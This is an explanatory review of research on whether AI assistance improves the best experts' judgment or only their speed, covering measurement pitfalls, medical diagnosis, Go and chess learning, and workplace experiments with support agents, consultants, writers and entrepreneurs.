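# Does AI assistance raise the ceiling of expert judgment or only its speed?

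## What it means to raise the ceiling, and how studies test it

Doctors, programmers, analysts and scientists now do much of their work with artificial intelligence (AI). A radiologist reads a scan beside a program's list of suspicious spots, and a programmer edits code that a language model drafted. This help can improve the work in two ways. It may let experts reach judgments that the best of them could not have reached alone, or it may help them reach sooner the judgments they would have reached anyway. Many experiments on people working with AI cannot distinguish between these two effects.

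Whether AI help raises the ceiling of expert judgment or only its speed matters most to anyone who has to check an AI's work. Suppose an AI system writes a security review of a large program, and an engineer must decide whether the review is right. If AI help only saves her time, she can check more reviews in a week, but she still won't catch a flaw that a good engineer couldn't find in a month. If it lets her find flaws she otherwise couldn't, she has some chance of keeping up as AI systems improve. Any plan for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves depends, at least in part, on AI help raising the ceiling of their judgment.

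### Speed, ceiling, and who gains

An *unaided expert* is a trained professional who works without AI but with the usual tools and references, so a doctor may still consult a textbook. An *assisted expert* is the same professional with access to an AI's output or advice. *Speed* is how quickly the expert reaches a judgment of a given quality. The *ceiling* is the best judgment the expert can reach on a task, given enough time.

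Most experiments report an *average gain*, the mean score with AI minus the mean score without it. That number can rise even if the ceiling doesn't. In a group of ten financial analysts, for example, the weaker five might score 50 out of 100 on a forecasting exercise without AI, and the stronger five 85. With AI, the weaker five reach 70 and the stronger five still score 85. The average has risen by ten points, but nobody has made a better forecast than the group could already make. A study of the ceiling therefore has to measure the *gain among top performers*, the people who scored highest on the task before they had AI.

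Even a gain among top performers can be a gain in speed, because an expert on a clock can turn saved minutes into better answers. Here is an invented radiologist, with the percentage of scans she reads correctly:

| | Ten minutes per scan | As long as she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 80 | 88 |
| Assisted | 87 | 88 |

A study that ran only the ten-minute condition would find a gain of seven points, and researchers might well conclude that AI had made her a better radiologist. The right-hand column is evidence against that conclusion. Because the AI drafted her report, she had time for a second look, which was all she had been missing. If the bottom right-hand figure had been 93, the ceiling would have risen.

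The clean test therefore compares the assisted expert with an unaided expert who has unlimited time. If the assisted expert does better even with limited time, AI has raised the ceiling. If they tie, the result is inconclusive, because the assisted expert might also have done better with more time. Both then need to be tested without a time limit.

Time limits can also change who seems to benefit. Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2025), in *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, followed 36 students through a graduate data-science course. On exercises of about 15 minutes, technically experienced students beat novices when both worked without AI, but with AI the researchers could no longer detect a gap. On homework, where everyone had plenty of time and could use AI, experience predicted grades again. The class was small, and the homework had no AI-free group, so the study can't show how much AI helped there.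 But the short exercises alone would have suggested that AI closes the gap between experienced students and novices. Time limits also matter when people are compared with AI. *PaperBench* (2025) tests the ability to replicate published machine-learning research. OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since surpassed, led in the early hours, but people who had or were pursuing machine-learning doctorates passed it after 24 hours.

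Unlimited expert time is expensive, so researchers mostly settle for less. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in designing AI experiments, uses the best human attempt on each task as its expert baseline. At least two experts try each task, under fixed limits on computing and hours. The best attempt is closer to a ceiling than the average would be, but the best of two attempts under such limits is probably below what the field could manage. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, developers should state how much time human participants had and which resources they could use. The rationale is that a badly run human test yields an artificially low human score.

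The distinction between raising the ceiling and adding speed blurs for very long tasks. If a question would take an unaided expert two hundred years of reading, no expert could have "all the time they want" to answer it, so an AI that does the reading in an afternoon has, for practical purposes, raised the ceiling. Most professional tasks in experiments are far shorter.

### The three scores

A good study reports scores for the unaided expert, the assisted expert, and the *AI alone*, meaning the AI's answer with no human changes. *Augmentation* means that the assisted expert does better than the unaided expert. *Synergy* means that the assisted expert also does better than the AI alone.

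Suppose a dermatologist judges 100 photographs of moles. She gets 78 right unaided and 85 right with an AI's advice, which is augmentation. If the AI alone gets 90 right, there is no synergy, and the clinic would have been more accurate using the AI without her. If the AI alone gets 80 right, the same 85 is synergy. The dermatologist's scores are the same in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish them without also measuring the AI alone.

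The third score is also needed because an expert can raise her ceiling just by copying the AI. With the stronger AI, the dermatologist could move from 78 to 90 by copying every answer. She would do better than she ever could unaided, however much time she had, but she would be useless as a check on the AI. Anyone who wants experts to supervise AI needs to know what the expert adds.

People working with an AI sometimes outperform both people alone and the AI alone, but not always. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, while the AI alone scored 73 percent. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI, and the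 AI alone again scored 73 percent.

Few studies report all three numbers. *AutoAnalysis*, by the same authors (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), is a meta-analysis (a pooling of many experiments) that AI agents keep up to date. Its October 2026 results cover 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, but only 171 of those effects come with a score for the AI alone. People with AI beat people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. Where the AI's own score was available, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the human alone and the AI alone. The authors warn that those 171 effects may come from unusual experiments. The pooled figures also mix speed with accuracy and creative quality, because a shorter completion time counts as better performance. So the 0.53 is good evidence that AI helps people, but very limited evidence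 about whether it raises the ceiling.

### Where the gains and losses come from

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, write the definition of synergy as a pair of inequalities. Let X be the truth about a case, H the human's own judgment, A the AI's, and F the final decision. Synergy holds when

Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X) and Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

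The first inequality is augmentation. To see what makes both hold, one has to sort the cases by who was right to begin with. For the dermatologist and the stronger AI, the 100 photographs might break down like this:

| Right before she saw the advice | Photographs | Right in her final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 72 | 72 |
| AI only | 18 | 10 |
| Dermatologist only | 6 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 0 |
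| Total | 100 | 85 |

As long as she never departs from an answer on which she and the AI agree, only the middle rows can affect her score with the AI. The AI alone scored 90. She corrected three of its errors and rejected eight of its correct answers, so her score with the AI was 90 + 3 − 8 = 85. She beats the AI alone only if she corrects more of its errors than she rejects of its correct answers. Compared with her own score of 78, the AI's help corrected ten of her errors but led her to abandon three correct answers, which also gives 78 + 10 − 3 = 85. If she had always known whether to trust her own answer or the AI's, she would have scored 96. Campagner and colleagues show that, in general, synergy depends on each side being able to correct the other's errors.

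The three photographs on which she gave up a correct answer are examples of *automation bias*, giving an AI's output more weight than it deserves, including following it when it is wrong. The eight on which she kept a wrong answer when the AI's was correct are examples of *automation neglect*, giving its output less weight than it deserves. The same person can show both, and their effects can cancel out in an average. Researchers can count these cases only if they record the expert's own answer before showing the AI's, which many do not.

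*Deskilling* is the loss of unaided skill through reliance on a tool. People's performance with AI does not show how much skill they retain without it, so a study of deskilling has to test them again without the AI after they have used it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) centers on this distinction between assisted performance and retained skill.

AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge well unaided. Many of these methods give the supervisor an AI helper, and they can succeed only if the helper makes the supervisor's judgments better and not just faster.

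### Traps in the measurement

A study can report all three scores, relax the time limit, and still mislead. One common reason is that the best experts already score near the maximum without AI. If the strongest expert answers 19 of 20 questions correctly on her own, AI can add only one point to her score, while a colleague who answers 11 can gain nine. AI will then appear to help weaker experts and barely help the strongest, whether or not that is true. Statisticians call this a ceiling effect, but the ceiling here is the test's maximum score, not the limit of anyone's judgment.

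Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, compared two kinds of AI training among staff at a clothing retailer and had a language model grade the documents that people wrote. On one task, 68.1 percent of the documents got the full 20 points, so the average had almost no room to show a difference. This was partly because of how the model graded. Human raters, who used more of the scale, gave a mean of 11.8 on that task, while the model gave 17.3. Studies can reduce this problem by using harder questions and a scale that leaves room above the best unaided score.

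Picking the top performers by a single noisy test produces a different illusion, *regression to the mean*. Anyone who scores extremely high once has usually been a bit lucky as well as good, and the luck does not carry over. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a student with a very high midterm mark, whose final mark is on average less extreme even though the student is no less able.

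If 100 doctors of exactly equal skill, each with a 70 percent chance of getting any case right, took a test of 20 cases, the top ten would average about 87 percent and the bottom ten about 51 by chance alone. If all of them then used an AI that added five percentage points to that chance, both groups would average about 75 percent on the next test. A careless analyst would report that AI lowered the best doctors' scores by 12 points and raised the worst doctors' by 24, when it helped everyone by five. Real doctors differ in skill, which makes the distortion smaller but doesn't change its direction. Like the cramped scale, this distortion makes AI seem to help only weak performers, so when a study finds that pattern, how the researchers chose their groups deserves a second look.

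One remedy is to use a longer record of past performance. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, sorts the agents by their average customer ratings from before the AI was introduced. A comparison group is better still. If a random half of the top scorers get the AI, both halves should fall back toward the average by the same amount, on average, so the remaining difference between them is due to the AI.

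The choice of test cases can tilt the result toward the AI. Many language models work best on text, so researchers often write their cases out. If a written case mentions a faint rash behind the patient's knee, somebody has already found the rash and decided it was worth writing down, which may have been the hard part. The test then doesn't measure how well a doctor finds rashes, and the AI doesn't need that skill. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), physicians had to question a simulated source of case information through a text chat, just as the AI did, and the researchers barred them from search engines and other online medical sources. They did this to measure what the doctors knew by themselves, and because many search engines now show AI-written summaries. But a doctor without references scores lower than an unaided expert in the sense above, so a lead over that doctor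 overstates the AI's advantage.

The contents of a case file can matter as much as its format. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) showed this by accident, when its models received images of radiology reports at a resolution too low to read. Most of the models' diagnostic scores were lower than with readable reports. A radiology report contains a specialist's reading of the scan, so part of the AI's apparent diagnostic skill had come from a person. A fairer test would take patients in the order they arrive, let the doctor examine them and look things up, and give the AI only what the hospital knew before any specialist had given an opinion.

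## The view that AI makes the best experts better

Optimists expect AI to raise the ceiling of expert judgment. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, expects doctors who work with AI to provide the highest tier of care. In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), he calls the rise of AI in health care "the greatest experiment in the history of medicine" and is cautiously optimistic that a "golden age" will follow. He argues that because doctors are burned out, costs are soaring and bureaucracy takes up time, AI "doesn't need to be perfect—it only needs to be better," as Penguin Random House's summary of his 2026 book, *A Giant Leap*, puts it. He also thinks the field has learned from its failures. Early work on medical AI started with diagnosis, which he describes in UCSF Magazine's *Is AI the Cure for Health Care's Biggest Challenges?* as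 "the hardest problem and the one with the highest stakes," and it didn't succeed.

The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians, two large doctors' organizations, hold that AI should support a physician's judgment and not replace it. The association prefers the term "augmented intelligence." One reason is accuracy, since a doctor can examine the patient and catch a program's mistakes. Another is responsibility, since somebody has to answer for the decision. The second reason would still apply if the AI alone were more accurate, so their position is only partly a prediction about who judges best. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes a blunter prediction from Theo Zanos, who heads the AI division at the health system Northwell: "A doctor that uses AI will replace a doctor that doesn't use AI."

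Most of Wachter's reasons concern ordinary care. If AI writes an exhausted doctor's notes, she will probably treat patients better, but she won't necessarily diagnose anything that a rested colleague would have missed. The claim about the *best* care needs a separate argument, and the main one is that people and AI make mistakes on different cases.

### The arithmetic of different mistakes

Suppose an expert errs on 20 percent of cases and an AI on 10 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.10 = 2 percent of cases. At least one of them is right on the rest, so someone who always knew which to believe would reach 98 percent accuracy. If their errors overlap more, so that both are wrong on 8 percent of cases, the limit is 92 percent, only two points above the AI alone.

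| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the expert right | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Limit for a perfect arbiter | 98 | 92 |

The expert scores 80 and the AI 90 in both columns, but she is a much better check on the AI when their errors are independent. She then has the right answer on eight of the AI's ten mistakes, compared with two when their errors overlap. Overruling the AI is also more likely to be wrong when errors overlap, because the AI is right in 12 of their 14 disagreements, compared with 18 of 26 when errors are independent.

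Some overlap in errors is likely, because a case that is hard for one judge is often hard for another. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, shows how much this overlap can reduce the benefit of combining judgments, in this case among people working without AI. If three people are each right with probability *p* and err independently, a majority vote is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). Participants were right 67.8 percent of the time on average, so the formula predicts 75.6 percent for a majority vote. Simulated committees of participants reached only 70.5 percent, so shared errors removed about two-thirds of the expected gain. Optimists reply that a person and an AI should share fewer blind spots than two people do, because they learned in different ways.

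### Pooling doctors and language models

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of that reply so far. It drew on the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors post short written cases and other doctors name the most likely diagnosis or rank several. In one case, a 40-year-old woman has had two weeks of worsening chest pain with cough and fever. She is wheezing, her X-ray is normal, and her history includes recent construction in Ohio, where the soil can carry a fungus that causes a lung infection called histoplasmosis. The researchers took 40,762 answers from physicians to 2,133 cases and asked five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, for up to five ranked diagnoses on each case.

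To combine the lists, the researchers gave a diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third of a point for third, and so on. They multiplied the points by a weight based on the source's accuracy on a separate fifth of the cases, then added them up. If a doctor lists pneumonia and then histoplasmosis, for example, and a model with the same weight lists histoplasmosis and then bronchitis, histoplasmosis gets 1.5 points, pneumonia 1 and bronchitis 0.5. The pooled answer is histoplasmosis, even though the doctor put it second. Correct diagnoses tend to rise because sources that are right name the same disease, while those that are wrong can name any of thousands.

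One doctor pooled with one model did better than either alone, and mixed groups beat groups of only doctors or only models. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. The models also agreed with one another more than with doctors, particularly when they were wrong, as one would expect if pooling helps because doctors and models make different mistakes.

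The possible gain depends on who is already in the group. In an earlier version of the paper, *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses* (Zöller, Kurvers and colleagues, 2024), the best single model had the right diagnosis among its five in 65.0 percent of cases, and all five models pooled had it in 71.8 percent. A single doctor listed it in about 51 percent. Depending on the model, the AI missed 34 to 54 percent of cases, and a single doctor named the diagnosis in 30 to 38 percent of those misses. For the best model, this implies that doctor and model both missed about 24 percent of all cases (0.34 × 0.70). Their errors overlapped more than independent errors would have, which would have given about 17 percent (0.34 × 0.49). Even someone who always chose correctly between their answers could therefore have been right in no more than about 76 percent of cases,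 roughly ten points above the model alone.

Groups of five doctors are a better guide to the ceiling than single doctors, because their pooled answer comes closer to the best judgment available without AI. The groups missed only 22 percent of cases, and the models named the correct diagnosis in 17 to 32 percent of those. Even if a perfect arbiter had chosen between the group's answer and the most helpful model's, accuracy could have risen only from 78 percent to about 85. That would still be a higher ceiling, but the possible gain was much smaller than for a single doctor.

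The physicians in this study answered on their own, and a formula later combined their answers with the AI's, so no doctor had to choose between the two. The result is good evidence that doctors and models make different mistakes, but it is no evidence that an expert assisted by AI can tell whose answer is wrong. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's incorrect one. Trials in which doctors see the AI's answer are therefore a harder test of the optimists' view.

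A hospital could also have the doctor and the AI judge each case separately and ask a second doctor only if they disagree, so the first doctor doesn't have to choose between the AI's answer and her own. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that this method, called a *hybrid confirmation tree*, is more accurate than giving people AI advice. If that is also true in hospitals, the best way to use AI may be to hide its answer from the doctor until she has committed to her own.

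The gain in practice is probably smaller than in the study. The platform's editors may favor instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues treat the improvement they found as a likely upper bound. Two of them cofounded the platform and have a financial interest in it. The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are far stronger. Adding a doctor helped the strongest model least, so the benefit may well have shrunk since.

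### Learning from a stronger player

Experts might also improve by learning from AI. A doctor whose judgment has improved this way can still use that judgment when the AI is switched off, and she doesn't need an arbiter between her and the AI. The best evidence comes from board games, where programs have long outplayed every human.

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. A year later it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his reaction: "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go." If he was right, even the best professionals had plenty of room to improve.

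*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. A superhuman AI program estimated the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move the program would have chosen, and a smaller gap meant a better move. Move quality rose significantly after superhuman AI arrived. Players also made more moves that hadn't appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better play.

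Other research links the improvement to AI. *Computers and chess masters* reviews a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of Go players' moves was fairly stable until a free program similar to AlphaGo came out in early 2017. It rose by over half a percentage point within a year and leveled off about two points above where it started, with younger players gaining more. A second study compared Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, with their peers. The peers improved significantly, but the soldiers did not. All of these players were professionals or close to it, so the gains can't come only from weak players catching up.

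The obvious objection is that players just memorized the program's openings. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* points to a steep rise since 2017 in how often people choose the same move as such a program, as copying would produce. New moves don't rule out memorization, because a player may have learned from a program a move that no professional had played before. The army comparison doesn't rule it out either, because it shows that access mattered but not how. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes Shin and colleagues as arguing that the programs also improve players' reasoning, and both could easily be true. The difference matters for supervising AI because a memorized answer doesn't help with a case the AI has never shown the supervisor.

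To rule out memorized answers, a study has to test players on positions they have not seen. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this in chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that separated the line of play it chose from lines it rejected. They kept a pattern, which they called a concept, only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples and apply it to new positions. That step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. They then dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because those concepts did not distinguish AlphaZero's games from human games well enough.

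In one resulting puzzle, a grandmaster playing White chose the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. This seemed to waste a move, but the pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later come out better after a queen sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved. They worked without an engine, unlike the teams of people and computers that once competed in chess. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

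Four grandmasters are a very small sample, and the authors call the result a proof of concept. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty) of 0.12. But if the 13 concepts are treated as separate observations, the counts of rises and falls imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than the paper's figure suggests. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for strange moves. The researchers checked for this kind of general effect in the weaker AlphaZero by giving it random positions from AlphaZero's games, which taught it much less, but they made no such comparison with the grandmasters. Testing a few dozen more grandmasters, half of them studying unrelated AlphaZero positions, would make the result much more convincing, though players of world-champion strength are hard to recruit.

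Games may also be unusually easy places to learn from a machine. A chess player knows that AlphaZero is stronger and finds out who won within hours. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, or never learn, which makes it hard to tell an AI's insight from its mistake. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls gameplay a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping human ones. The cancer experiment in *Tool and Trainer?* hints that people can learn from AI outside games too. Participants who trained with AI and then worked without it caught 74.7 percent of cancers, while those who had AI only during the work caught 70.6 percent. The difference is only just statistically significant, and people can also catch more cancers simply by diagnosing cancer more often.

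## The view that AI saves time and lifts weaker workers but not the best

Economists who study office work have mostly found in experiments that AI makes people faster and brings weak performers closer to strong ones, while the strongest gain little except time. If the strongest gain only time, AI does not raise the ceiling of expert judgment. Some economists hope that it will still narrow inequality, unlike earlier waves of computing, which mainly helped skilled and educated workers.

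The argument combines two claims, that weaker workers gain more than stronger ones and that the best gain nothing. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

### Passing on the habits of good workers

The usual explanation comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a study of 5,172 customer support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Chats lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. An AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore. The paper's final version came out in 2025, but the company introduced the tool in 2020 and 2021.

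Its developer had trained it on past chats labeled by outcome, giving extra weight to chats by top performers. If a customer wrote that she couldn't log in, a new agent would therefore see roughly what a top agent would have asked next, so top agents themselves would see little that was new.

Agents with the tool solved 15 percent more problems per hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked agents by their earlier speed, success rate and customer satisfaction. The bottom fifth improved by 36 percent. The top fifth showed no significant change in problems solved per hour, and their success rate and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. Weaker agents' chats also became more like stronger agents' in wording, as one would expect if the tool was passing on good habits. The top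 agents' output didn't fall after they got the tool, as it would have if regression to the mean explained the split.

The reason quality slipped among top agents is less clear. They accepted more suggestions over the months, as weaker agents did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the suggestions distracted them, or that they settled for an adequate reply when they could have written a better one.

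*Generative AI in Action* reports a randomized trial of an AI tool with 5,940 customer service agents at Alibaba in early 2024. Over four weeks, access to the tool raised the customer ratings of the bottom fifth of agents by 0.81 points on a five-point scale and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.28. Slightly more of the top agents' customers also came back within three days with the same problem. Agents there handle two or three chats at once, and top agents who used the tool spent longer in their other chats and answered more slowly, so the tool seems to have disrupted a routine that worked. Automation bias is an unlikely cause, because the top agents used the tool in only 18 percent of their chats, compared with 39 percent for the bottom fifth, and were more skeptical of it.

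The difference between AI's effects on weaker and top agents at Alibaba may be exaggerated. The simple average of the effects in the five groups is about 0.16 points, counting the one group with no detectable effect as zero, but the overall effect was only 0.04. The weaker agents may have had less weight in the overall figure, or some regression to the mean may have affected the comparison. All the agents had also been in the job for less than a year, so the top agents were the best among newcomers.

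Support work is a poor place to test whether AI improves the best experts' judgment. Alibaba's rules fixed which remedies an agent could offer, so even a superb diagnosis could only lead to the same refund or exchange as an ordinary one.

### Writers and consultants

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang found a similar pattern in writing. In early 2023 they paid 453 marketers, consultants, data analysts and other professionals to do two short writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as a press release or a plan for analyzing data. For the second task, a random half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

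People with access to ChatGPT finished 40 percent faster, and their grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher. Those who had done badly on the first task gained one to two points and saved about ten minutes. Those who had done well also saved about ten minutes, but their grades stayed the same. Some participants could earn an extra three dollars for a grade of 6 or 7, and ChatGPT users in that group cut their time by a similar amount.

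Nearly everyone handed in roughly what ChatGPT had written. A third said they changed nothing, and those who edited spent about three minutes on it. Their work was better than what people produced without ChatGPT, but it earned no higher grades than raw ChatGPT output.

Copying is enough to produce this pattern, even if nobody picks up a good habit. Suppose each worker hands in her own draft or the AI's, whichever is better. If her draft would earn a grade of *s* and the AI's a grade of *a*, she gains *a* − *s* when the AI's is better and nothing otherwise. Here are three invented workers, graded out of 10:

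| Own draft | With an AI that writes at 6 | With an AI that writes at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 |

With the weaker AI, the first worker gains three points, the second gains one and the third gains nothing. With the stronger AI, all three gain, though the weakest still gains the most. So a study may find no gain at the top only because the AI it tested was no better than the top performers. The best workers may also do worse with AI. In the table, the third worker drops from 8 to 6 if she pastes in the weaker AI's draft without reading it.

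*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which hires about 1 percent of applicants. About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks on inventing and marketing a new shoe, from listing ideas to drafting a press release. Some used GPT-4, then the most capable model available. On a scale of 1 to 10, unaided consultants averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who also got brief training in how to use it averaged 5.9. Consultants with GPT-4 also worked about 25 percent faster.

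Economists often cite this experiment as evidence that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experiment as showing that consultants who had scored in the lower half on a warm-up task improved by about 43 percent, and those in the upper half by 17 percent. But the chart behind these figures compares AI users' warm-up and main-task scores without a control group, so regression to the mean inflates the first figure and shrinks the second. Percentages also exaggerate the difference because the lower half started from lower scores.

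The comparison with unaided consultants is more informative about the ceiling. If the unaided group's scores followed a bell curve, the best of its 130 members would have scored about 5.5, slightly less than the average consultant with GPT-4. The paper's test statistics also imply that a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 outscored a randomly chosen unaided one about 93 percent of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can't lift people past the best unaided work. A defender of that claim could reply that unaided consultants finished only 82 percent of the tasks in the time allowed and might have written better answers with more time.

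They could also object that graders were reading documents, which GPT-4 is good at writing. The rest of the experiment partly supports this objection. The other half of the consultants got a task that the researchers had designed to be hard for GPT-4. They had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. Unaided consultants got it right 84.5 percent of the time, those with GPT-4 70.6 percent, and those with GPT-4 and training 60 percent. Both groups with GPT-4 finished sooner, averaging 26 to 31 minutes instead of 38. Graders who hadn't been told the right answer rated the advice written with GPT-4 as more coherent, even when it was wrong.

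Current models would probably solve that case. The researchers picked it because GPT-4 failed at it, so the result is evidence of what happens when experts use an AI that is wrong, but not of how often that happens.

### Newer models and other kinds of work

Leveling also shows up with newer models. In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss. They had to use a short report to work out why a business, such as a cafeteria, was in trouble and propose a solution. A random half could use an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1. Without it, participants who had completed more than half of a college or technical degree outscored less educated ones by 0.55 standard deviations. The assistant reduced this gap by 75 percent, to 0.14. Most participants who used the assistant pasted its text into their answer unchanged.

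Both groups improved a great deal, by 1.24 standard deviations for the less educated and 0.83 for the more educated. This is leveling in the sense that the weaker performers gained more. With AI, only about 21 percent of the more educated participants and 13 percent of the less educated reached the top band of 9.75 or more out of 10, so the scale's upper limit can't explain much of the leveling.

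The other 79 percent had not necessarily reached the limit of their judgment. Participants had up to an hour for the whole session, and the more educated ones with AI spent about nine minutes on the email. Most of them could presumably have done better by trying harder. A degree also doesn't make someone an expert at diagnosing a failing cafeteria, so the study can't show what AI does for the best people at this kind of work.

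In law, the harm to strong performers seems to have faded as models improved. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* summarizes an early experiment by Choi and Schwarcz on law-school exams, in which AI helped the weakest students enormously but made the stronger ones do worse. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a later experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues with OpenAI's o1-preview, which improved the work of students with lower grades more, without harming that of better students. A second tool described in the same review drew on a database of legal sources and helped students of different ability more evenly. These were students, not practicing lawyers, and the experiments may differ in much besides the AI. Still, if students tend to copy the AI's answers, a better model would be expected to remove the loss among the strongest.

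A forecasting experiment offers a check on the idea that AI works by passing on good habits. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues gave some people an assistant instructed to follow ten rules of "superforecasting," the methods of people with exceptional forecasting records. Others got an assistant instructed to give noisy advice. Both assistants ran on GPT-4-Turbo, and both groups forecast more accurately than a control group with a weaker model that offered no predictions. If the benefit came mainly from good habits, the first assistant should have helped more. The researchers detected no difference between the two, but with only six questions, they could easily have missed one. Because the control group also had an AI, the result doesn't show how much either assistant would add to the work of a good forecaster with no AI.

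### When stronger performers gain more

Among small business owners in Kenya, the pattern reversed. Otis and colleagues recruited 640 owners of farms, restaurants, clothing shops and internet cafés, and gave half of them a GPT-4 business assistant over WhatsApp and the other half standard training guides. According to *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit overall. But it made owners whose businesses were already doing badly do nearly 10 percent worse, while those who were doing well "may have benefited by over 15%."

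Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so the difference seems to come from which advice they acted on. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers works, weaker owners were more likely to follow generic tips, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which could cost them money without fixing the underlying problem. Stronger owners tended to pick advice that suited their circumstances. If an assistant gives a restaurant owner ten ideas and three are good, an owner who can spot those three will benefit, while one who picks at random will mostly act on bad ones.

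The gain among strong owners is less certain than the loss among weak ones, as the paper's "may have" indicates. The owners also reported their own revenue and profit. And running a restaurant that earns more than its neighbors is only loosely comparable to working at the limit of expert judgment. Still, the result shows that AI doesn't automatically narrow the gap between weak and strong performers.

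Other studies found similar results. Cruces and colleagues mention one of a university debating competition, in which better debaters gained more from AI, and one of programmers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones.

Which skills people have may also matter. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to teach themselves a technical subject with a language model or with traditional resources. Skill at getting useful answers from the model, filtering them and checking them predicted who gained from it, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People with little of this skill gained little, and some did worse. An expert in a subject could therefore be a poor user of AI, and a study that ranks people only by their unaided scores would miss this.

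### Why the results differ

The most common explanation is the type of task. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), less skilled users gain most on well-defined tasks, and more skilled users tend to gain more as tasks become complex and open-ended. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (An, 2025) argues that on routine work AI supplies a competent answer that an expert could already produce, while on complex work it supplies raw material, and somebody has to pose the right problem, judge the result and guide the next attempt. Because language models also tend to agree with their users, an expert's corrections improve a draft, but a novice's misconceptions make it worse.

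An's own evidence is informal observation of ten to twenty colleagues, which the paper presents as a source of hypotheses. The paper also says the consultants gained about equally on tasks that suited GPT-4, but the lower half actually improved more.

Open-endedness can't be the whole explanation. Inventing a shoe and planning its launch is about as open-ended as office work gets, and the weaker consultants still seem to have gained more. How hard people find a task doesn't explain the results well either. AI hurt performance on the brand case because the case was hard for the AI, even though most unaided consultants solved it.

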